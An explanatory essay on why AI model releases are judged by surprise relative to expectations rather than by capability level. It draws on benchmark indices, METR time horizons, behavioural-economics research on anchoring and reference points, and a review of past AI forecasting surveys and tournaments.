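# How Expectations Shape the Perception and Governance of AI Progress

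## What does it mean to judge an AI model against expectations?

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, release new versions several times a year. After each release, testers examine the model, the company publishes comparisons, reporters write about who now leads, and investors and officials decide whether anything needs to change. People often call a model a breakthrough or a letdown based on what they had expected from it, but the harm it could do depends on its abilities and how well the world has prepared for them.

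### Level, change and surprise

News of a release tends to run three quantities together. A model's *level* is what it can do in absolute terms, whatever anyone expected. Its *change* is the difference between its level and that of the model before it. Its *surprise* is the gap between its level and the level somebody expected:

surprise = observed level − expected level

The *surprise* is the difference between a model's performance and what people expected. It is positive when the model beats the expectation and negative when it falls short. The *reference point* is what people compare the model with, such as the previous model, a forecast or a company's promise. An *expectation-relative judgment* is an assessment that depends on the surprise and not only on how well the model performs.

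Careful evaluators distinguish how much a model improves on an earlier one from how capable it is. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above" an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR also thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. This second judgment is about the model's level of capability and doesn't depend on a comparison with Fable 5.1.

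The formula for surprise compares a model's observed level with the level a forecaster expected, so a large surprise can mean a remarkable model or a poor forecaster. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general ability explained below. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, has fitted one line to the record scores of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another to the record scores of older models. Extending the line for older models to December 2025 gives an expected score of about 141 and a surprise of 14 points, while the line for reasoning models gives 155 and no surprise. Epoch AI drew both lines afterwards, so nobody held exactly these two forecasts, but they show how the same score can be a large surprise or none, depending on the forecast.

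### How researchers measure a model's level

Most measurement starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The result is usually a percentage. A benchmark becomes *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's 2026 announcement of that model, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. A model far better at mathematics than Astra could add only two points to the first score. Saturation therefore also limits how far a model can exceed expectations, since no model can beat a forecast of 98% by much. Benchmarks also fail to separate models at the bottom of the range, where weak and very weak models all score zero.

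Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out a way around the problem, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of it. The idea comes from educational testing. Suppose two classes sit different exams, but a few students sit both. From those students' marks an examiner can work out which exam was harder, and then place every student from both classes on one scale. Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. Each model gets a capability number, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty number, D, on the same scale, and a slope, α. A computer then adjusts all these numbers together until the scores they predict come as close as possible to the real ones, using this rule:

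expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, higher when its capability exceeds that difficulty, and lower when it falls short. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. The same progress therefore looks much larger on ARC-AGI. Steep benchmarks also saturate sooner. A model has to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

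The fit does not use release dates, so the steady rise of scores over time is a finding rather than an assumption. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and all other scores are scaled relative to those two. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that "Absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves." A score of 174 describes no particular skill and has meaning only in comparison with other models' scores. The ECI is therefore a good measure of change and surprise but a rather poor measure of danger.

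It also combines many abilities into one number. Lee computed separate scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. An official worried about hacking and a mathematician hoping for proofs would want different scores.

Every new result can shift the scores of older models, because the method fits all the results jointly. Lee gave Astra's overall score as 166. By November 2026 it was 169, after further data and a change in the statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presented that change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty ranges. The new method cannot handle perfect scores, so Epoch AI trims 100% to 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026)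 criticized the method because its results are sensitive to that choice. As more benchmarks saturate, the choice will affect more of the data.

The other widely used measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

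Readers often mistake the figure for the time an AI can work alone, but agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a person's job, because METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained, and the people it times are closer to new hires than to staff who know the project.

Time-horizon measurements saturate too. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described its enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated", and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The choice of tasks affects even the measured speed of progress. When METR (2026) moved to the larger set in January, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR has since added longer tasks. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment,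 Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the rest of the title that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Drawing on that update and press coverage of it, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now manage tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

The two measures track each other fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

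### Fitting a trend and counting in months

A *trend* is a line fitted to past scores and extended forward as a forecast. For the ECI, Epoch AI uses only models that had the top score on the day they were released, and fits the straight line with the smallest total squared error to their scores and release dates. The line for reasoning models since September 2024 is fitted to 13 models and rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for older, non-reasoning models.

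Dividing a gap in points by the trend line's slope in points per year, then multiplying by twelve, gives the gap in months of usual progress. Months are easier to grasp than points, but they depend on which line is used. A gap of seven points is six months on the newer line, which rises 14 points a year, and 14 months on the older one.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and it scored 174. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the previous high was Astra's 169. The five-point gain equals a little over four months of usual progress, but Epoch AI's September 1 data did not yet include Astra, so at most about ten weeks separated the two records. A reader who remembered Astra's earlier score of 166, from a different version of the scale, would have mistakenly counted eight points, or seven months of progress.

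That is the change, but measuring the surprise requires a forecast as the reference point. Epoch AI's trend line is at about 168 for mid-November, and Fable 5.2 scored six points higher. The line would not reach 174 until April 2027, so the model came about five months "ahead of trend".

Epoch AI also publishes a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score nine times in ten. That week the range was 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the upper edge, and under the old pattern a model would score that high about one time in twenty. The line predates both Astra and the new scoring method, so the gap could easily be a point larger or smaller. Bogaart and colleagues called the jump notable and added that it was "just one data point".

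### One score, several verdicts

Now suppose Anthropic had promised investors a score of 180, and safety researchers had agreed that any model above 172 needs much stronger safeguards. Both figures are invented.

| Reference point | Value | Gap for a score of 174 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record, GPT-6 Astra | 169 | +5 | A new record |
| Epoch AI's trend for mid-November 2026 | 168 | +6 | About five months early |
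| Company's promise (invented) | 180 | −6 | A disappointment |
| Danger line (invented) | 172 | +2 | A hazard |

All four verdicts are correct, and a newspaper could use any of them as its headline, but they respond differently when expectations change. If the company had promised 170, the model would have been a triumph instead of a disappointment, but it would still have exceeded the danger line by the same amount. The danger line is also a reference point, but it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. Real safety rules draw this line with *capability thresholds* rather than ECI points. These are specified abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, that require stronger safeguards once a model has them.

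A fixed standard can also show that a record-holding model still falls short of a level that matters. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

### Who compares with what

Companies often compare a new model with their own previous one, and the new model usually comes out ahead. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, against 65.7% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol, and took 40 minutes per task compared with Sol's 75. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as more capable than any model it had "ever made generally available", which excludes any stronger models the company had kept from general release.

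Journalists tend to judge a new model by its rank. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Fable 5 had taken first place on the ECI with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, and quoted a post that used the word "dethroning". One point is less than a month of usual progress. Epoch AI later put Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely, so Fable 5 may not have taken the lead.

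Investors naturally judge news against what the market already believes, because share prices already reflect the news it expects. A model's reputation sets a similar reference point. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, called Google's Gemini 4 Neon an "impressive improvement" that was "still overrated". Both descriptions can hold because the model improved a lot but still fell short of its reputation.

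Officials have more reason to compare a model with its rivals and with legal thresholds, and a lead measured in months is useful to them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, performed as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. For a government, that gap is an estimate of how long defenders have before an ability becomes available to everyone. Officials also read the newspapers and, like other people, tend to notice departures from a reference point more than the level itself, a habit psychologists have studied for decades.

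### Does reacting to surprise lead to wrong responses to risk?

On Epoch AI's trend, the best score would reach the invented danger line of 172 in late February 2027. A model that reached it on schedule would surprise nobody, but it would need the same safeguards as one that caused general alarm by reaching it in November. Conversely, a model far below the line could cause a panic merely because people had expected even less of it. If attention follows surprise, it could come too late in the first case and be misdirected in the second.

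But there is a serious case for paying attention to surprise, because laws, safeguards and defences take time to build and people use forecasts to schedule them. A model that arrives five months early is evidence that the schedule is wrong. If progress had doubled to 28 points a year, the next 14 points would take six months instead of twelve, and anyone who looked only at today's level would miss the change.

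It is hard to tell a real acceleration from chance variation. Ho and colleagues tested a detector that uses the ratio of the slopes before and after a suspected break, which AI companies also use when they assess danger. On simulated data, it usually caught a doubling of speed within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations in which nothing had sped up.

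## Why do people respond to surprise more than to level?

Psychologists and economists have spent half a century studying how people judge things against a starting point. They have looked at guesses about geography, counting zeros for small payments, ratings of a flu vaccination and online complaints about the weather. None of these studies involved judging an AI model, so applying their findings to AI releases is an inference. The evidence is also much stronger for some of the effects than for others.

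### Anchoring on a number

People who have to guess an unfamiliar quantity usually start from a number at hand and tend to adjust it too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. Subjects who started from 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who started from 65 gave 45%. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

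Anchoring has held up well when other laboratories tested it. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. For anchoring, it used four questions: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the US. Before answering, some people saw a number that was clearly too low and others saw one that was clearly too high. The two groups' answers differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, depending on the question, and the difference was statistically significant in all 36 samples. Two of the other effects, which involved glimpses of a flag or of banknotes, did not replicate.

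Klein and colleagues took their four questions from a 1995 study rather than the wheel-of-fortune experiment, so they did not test whether a visibly random number works as well. That matters little for AI, where people usually start from a previous score or a company's claim, which they have some reason to take seriously. In the autumn of 2026, someone guessing the next record on the Epoch Capabilities Index would probably have started from the existing record of 169 and added too little.

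Anchoring may also make people too sure of their guesses. Tversky and Kahneman describe studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value. In most of these studies, the true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time, instead of 2%. They attribute this to people starting from their best guess and not moving far enough from it in either direction. People who forecast this way will be surprised far more often than they expect.

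But these are errors in estimating numbers, which are very different from alarm about a technology. Anchoring can even work against disappointment, because someone who anchors on a company's extravagant promise should rate the finished model too highly. To explain disappointment, we need a process in which high expectations lower people's judgments.

### When a good result feels like a loss

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed such a process. In their model, a person's satisfaction with an outcome depends on the outcome itself and on how it compares with what the person recently expected:

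u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here, c is what the person gets and r is the reference point, or what the person expected to get. The ordinary value of the outcome, m(c), represents level. The function μ turns the gap between the actual and expected values into a feeling of gain or loss. In a common simple version, μ(x) equals ηx for a gain and ηλx for a loss. The weight η sets how much gaps matter compared with level, and λ, which is greater than 1, sets how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. Economists call this asymmetry *loss aversion*.

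Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 but gets $50,000. The table compares that employee with two others. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and the values η = 1 and λ = 2 are invented.

| Expected salary | Actual salary | Gain or loss term | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | −20 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 40 | 48 | +8 | 56 |

The employee on $48,000 ends up happier than both colleagues on $50,000. If η were zero, satisfaction would follow pay alone.

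Expectations are often vague, so the model compares the outcome with everything the person thought possible. Suppose someone expects a coin flip to decide between $0 and $100, and then receives $50. That is a gain of 50 compared with $0 and a loss of 50 compared with $100, and the loss counts double. The average of +50 and −100 is −25, so the payment feels like a loss even though it equals the average expectation. An AI model released after wild rumors could disappoint people in the same way, even if it landed in the middle of what they had thought possible.

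Loss aversion might also make an investor react more strongly to a model that falls short of expectations, and an official who worries about cyberattacks react more strongly to one that exceeds them, because they count different outcomes as losses. But the theory is about feelings and choices, and it doesn't imply that the disappointed employee misjudges what $50,000 will buy. Similarly, an official could be shocked by a model and still estimate its abilities correctly.

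In *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2009), Abeler, Falk and colleagues tested the idea with a deliberately boring job. Students at the University of Bonn counted the zeros in tables of 150 digits, for 20 cents a table, and could stop whenever they liked within an hour. Before starting, each student chose one of two sealed envelopes, which they opened only after they stopped work. One envelope entitled the student to the money earned by counting, and the other to a fixed sum, which was 3 euros for 60 students and 7 euros for another 60.

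Counting more could not change the fixed sum, so a student who weighed only pay against boredom should have ignored it. Yet students with the 7-euro card worked until they had earned about 2 euros more on average than those with the 3-euro card. Many in each group stopped exactly when their earnings equaled the fixed sum, at which point neither envelope could disappoint them. To test whether merely seeing a number had caused this, Abeler and colleagues had a third group of 60 read "3 euros" just as often, but as a possible bonus on top of their earnings. The cluster of people stopping at 3 euros disappeared, so simple anchoring doesn't explain the result.

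Later tests have given the theory less support. A replication with a substantially larger sample reproduced the effect only weakly. In *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017) also varied expectations in a paid task. The theory predicts that effort should move steadily in one direction as expectations rise, but effort did not follow that pattern.

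People tend to value an object more once they own it, which Kőszegi and Rabin explain by the owner's expectation of keeping it. Heffetz and List (2014) tested this explanation in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?* A coin flip assigned each subject a mug or a pen, and some subjects learned that they had a 99% chance of having to keep what they got. The assignment could affect what people chose, but their expectations of keeping the object did not play a large role.

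The mixed results may partly reflect differences between people. Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, argue that people with different attitudes to gains and losses should respond to the same change in expectations in opposite directions. An experiment that averages over them can miss an effect present in each. That is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it means that nobody can predict from the theory alone how a mixed crowd of investors, reporters and officials will react.

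### Satisfaction and hype

Marketing researchers arrived at a similar idea by studying customers. *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (Oliver, 1980) reports a two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu inoculation. In Oliver's model, satisfaction depends on what a person expected and on *disconfirmation*, how much better or worse the experience was than expected. Satisfaction then influences attitudes and intention to buy. Disconfirmation is close to what people mean when they say that an AI model beat or missed expectations.

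Expectations enter this model twice, which matters for hype. Here is the idea as a simple sum, with weights a and b:

satisfaction = a × expectation + b × (experience − expectation)

If a company raises expectations by one point and the product stays the same, satisfaction changes by a − b, where a is the gain from people experiencing the product more favorably because they expect more, and b is the loss from comparing it with a higher promise. Hype helps the company when a is larger and backfires when b is larger. Knowing that people compare a model with a promise therefore isn't enough to tell whether the promise helped or hurt.

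One objection to this account is that a customer who expects terrible service and gets it is hardly satisfied, even though the service matched the expectation. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory*, a reference page on this line of research, lists other standards that researchers have proposed to deal with this problem, including desires, ideals, fairness and past experience with a brand. An AI model could likewise perform exactly as badly as forecast and still annoy a programmer who needed it to work.

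A run of releases can also disappoint people without any hype. Tversky and Kahneman describe flight instructors who noticed that trainees usually landed worse after praise for an exceptionally smooth landing, and better after harsh criticism for a rough one. Unusually smooth or rough landings are partly luck, so the next one will usually be closer to the trainee's average whatever the instructor says, but the instructors concluded that praise does harm. If an AI model's outstanding test result is also partly luck, people who take it as their reference point will probably find the next gain disappointing, and they may invent a cause for a slowdown that didn't happen.

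### Surprise as a change of mind

People have to notice a model before they can be pleased or alarmed by it. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed that what catches the eye is whatever changes an observer's beliefs. They defined *Bayesian surprise* as the difference between those beliefs before and after the observer sees some data. Baldi and Itti (2010), in *Of bits and wows*, measure the difference with a quantity called relative entropy, which can be written as:

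Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | data) × log₂[P(h | data) / P(h)]

P(h) is the probability that the observer gave to a hypothesis h before seeing the data, and P(h | data) is the probability afterwards. The sum runs over all the hypotheses the observer has in mind. If the data change none of the probabilities, every logarithm is zero, so the surprise is zero too.

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes someone's beliefs, so a rare event doesn't necessarily produce much of it. This week's winning lottery numbers were extremely improbable, but they change nobody's mind about anything. Bayesian surprise also differs from the gap in points between a score and a forecast, because the same gap can change two observers' beliefs by different amounts. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above trend, which had roughly a one-in-twenty chance under the old pattern of progress. Suppose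 the chance would have been one in four if progress had sped up (an invented figure). An observer who had put the probability of a speedup at 10% should now put it at 36%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.34 bits. One who had put it at 1% has more reason to treat the score as a fluke and should move only to about 5%, a surprise about a sixth as large.

Itti and Baldi tested their measure of surprise on people watching television. A computer program calculated how surprising each part of the picture was, and 72% of the viewers' gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average. The experiment supports a link between surprise and a very basic kind of attention, the eye movements people make in a fraction of a second. News of an AI model, by contrast, reaches most people through editors and friends who have already decided that it deserves attention.

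### Why steady doubling keeps surprising people

Some surprises come from the way people imagine growth. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median answer was 512 among students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward by far too little.

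People make a similar mistake with exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor at every step. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) summarize the results with a simple model in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If the true growth factor per step is e^b, people continue the series as if it were αe^(βb), with α at or slightly above 1 and β typically below 0.2. If a quantity doubles at every step and β is 0.2, people expect it to grow by about 15% per step instead of 100%.

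At its recent pace, AI's time horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, from roughly 40 hours to 400. Someone with a β of 0.2 would expect it to grow by a factor of only 1.6, to about 64 hours. A year later, the same person would start from 400 hours and expect about 640, but the trend would have reached about 4,000. Each year's result would be more than six times what the person expected, so headlines about a sudden acceleration could appear every year even though the growth rate had never changed.

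Longer experience might not help much. Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more points of a series did not improve their extrapolations. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people made considerably smaller errors when the series fell instead of rising, and about a quarter of those who worked with numbers gave statistically correct answers. People might also grasp AI progress better from the falling price of a fixed task than from the rising length of the tasks that models can do, but that would need its own test.

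The bias also appears outside the laboratory tasks of the 1970s. Schonger and Sele (2021) cite research documenting it in judgments about plant growth, pollution, economic growth and personal finance. The Covid-19 pandemic revived interest in it.

These studies examine intuition, but professional forecasters can chart the data, and how easily they can extend the trend depends on the measure they plot. Recent progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index is roughly a straight line, which is easy to extend. Over the same period, the time horizon curves steeply upward unless it is plotted on a logarithmic scale. An analyst who works with the index therefore has less excuse for underestimating growth than a newspaper reader who hears that models' time horizons have grown from hours to days.

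### Getting used to a new normal

People can also stop noticing a change that continues, and the best evidence for this comes from weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich, Lehner and colleagues, 2019) used more than two billion social media posts from the United States to compare how much people in each county talked about the weather with how unusual the week's temperature was for that place. Unusual temperatures set off more talk at first, but the extra talk faded as the same temperatures came back year after year. People's idea of normal weather seemed to come from roughly two to eight years earlier, not from the longer historical record.

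Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of the posts. People who had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures still sounded just as unhappy during them, so they hadn't adapted to the heat or the cold. This is the closest parallel to the worry about AI, because extreme temperatures kept harming people even after they were no longer surprising enough to discuss.

If a quantity rises by s units a year and people compare it with its level L years ago, they always see a gap of s × L. If the index rises 14 points a year and the baseline is half a year old, the gap is seven points, whether the best model scores 170 or 270. Moore and colleagues reached a similar result with climate projections. Measured against people's shifting baseline, temperature anomalies remain small and hard to distinguish from zero throughout the 21st century, even as absolute temperatures rise substantially.

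People can respond more to surprise than to level and still be repeatedly surprised by exponential growth. Those who underestimate the growth may be surprised by about the same amount each year, and their reaction can stay the same size or fade while the level rises. If they learn the growth rate, the surprise disappears. In either case, their alarm would not grow with the models' capabilities.

Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes that the weather study doesn't show that fading remarks change what people believe about climate change. Those beliefs also come from politics and from what people think scientists agree on. People may likewise stop posting about each new AI model and remain just as worried about AI.

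### "I knew it all along"

People can forget that an event surprised them. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. He told each of four groups that a different outcome had really happened: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. He told a fifth group nothing about the outcome. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been. People rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, whether or not that was true. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. Being told the outcome also changed which facts in the account people considered relevant.

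The evidence is less solid than for anchoring. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the 1975 study. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants in its first study. Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original experiment has low replicability.

If hindsight bias applies to AI, it would make bad expectations hard to correct. Someone might think in January that a model could not do a certain job, then see one do it in June. By December, they might recall that it had always looked likely, and so see no reason to raise their next forecast. Researchers can catch this error by comparing results with dated predictions written in advance, and AI forecasters have made many of these.

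## How accurate were the forecasts that AI progress was judged against?

Forecasters have recorded predictions about AI with specific dates since at least 2016, and enough of those dates have passed to judge the predictions' accuracy. Most of the errors were underestimates of how fast AI would progress. But one survey predicted the best score on a very hard mathematics benchmark to within a percentage point, and several company leaders promised more than they delivered.

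### The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked 352 AI scientists when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, beating people at the video game Angry Birds or writing a high school history essay. In June 2023 the writer Scott Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*, using the median year by which they gave AI an even chance of reaching each milestone. Six milestones had come earlier than that year, and six had come later or were overdue, so he called the experts' overall record "just right". Their median year for the history essay was 2023, the year he credits AI with writing one. Only Angry Birds fell outside the experts' 90% confidence range.

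This is the best evidence that experts don't always expect too little of AI, but the even score combines two opposite errors. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, and the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that games and robotics advanced more slowly than the experts expected, while language and programming advanced faster. Alexander also couldn't yet grade the longest-range forecasts, such as the median of 2066 for proving new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. The answers also depended heavily on wording. The median was 2061 when Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when she asked the same thing about every occupation.

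Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the new group of experts forecast far less accurately. By the time Alexander wrote, nine milestones had come earlier than the experts' median date and none had come later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Some had happened before the survey began. For example, an AI beat champion poker players in 2019, but the experts predicted this for 2027. They may have thought these were trick questions. But they did no better on five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey ended, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

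Alexander suspects that many experts pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for something hard but possible, instead of working out a date. If everyone did this, the predicted dates would have become six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If everyone had kept their original dates, there would have been no shift. The median shift was three years. The same habit could have made the 2016 group look prescient and the 2022 group look foolish.

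### Steinhardt's contest on hard benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. He asked them to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. The hardest was MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics contests, where the record was then 6.9%.

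Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that forecasters had predicted a score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark for June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. They had expected scores to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly bold. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 68%. The forecasters had thought both results extremely unlikely. Progress was somewhat slower than they predicted on the one robustness benchmark, which tests whether a system can recognize images that someone has altered to fool it.

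The size of the MATH error was partly luck, because researchers published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the same forecast would have been too high. But timing wasn't the only reason for the error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong track record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, four years later. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3%.

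Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought his own MATH forecast, which was even further off than the crowd's, would probably still have missed with a wider range. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

Some forecasters improved with a year of practice. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 and compared them with the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH record in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. GPT-4's MMLU score would therefore have surprised someone who followed Hypermind much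 more than someone who followed Metaculus.

Metaculus users also answered Barnett's (2021) question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* The site shows a forecast of 95% and a result of 94.8%, but users could revise their answers until the last day, which makes the small error less impressive.

### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were experts on AI or other global dangers, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that a US government tournament from 2011 to 2015 had shown that tracking forecasters' accuracy could identify such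 people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four things AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
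| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters gave the four outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%, against 24.6% for the AI experts. This average is better evidence of their accuracy than any single forecast, since an event given a 2.3% chance can happen without the forecaster being wrong. But the four outcomes are not independent evidence, because they all depended on much the same progress in language models. Anyone who underestimated that progress would have given all four too low a probability.

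Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Both expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and the superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had come due, so a general lack of skill does not explain the superforecasters' trouble forecasting AI.

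Neither the individual forecasters in the two groups nor the median of all forecasts beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such a rule tends to predict well, but the result still gives some support to using trend lines, such as Epoch AI's, as reference points.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) collects participants' arguments and longer-range forecasts. Some participants argued that recent progress in AI was impressive, and others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past. Superforecasters expected advanced AI, defined partly by its ability to pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, by 2060, and experts expected it by 2046. The superforecasters' answers converged during the tournament, while the AI specialists' answers diverged. Neither date has arrived,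 and accuracy on the early questions is weak evidence of who will be right, since the Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

### A good year for benchmark forecasts

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to make forecasts for 2025, and 421 people did. They were hardly typical of the public, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed their forecasts after the year ended.

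| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
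| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

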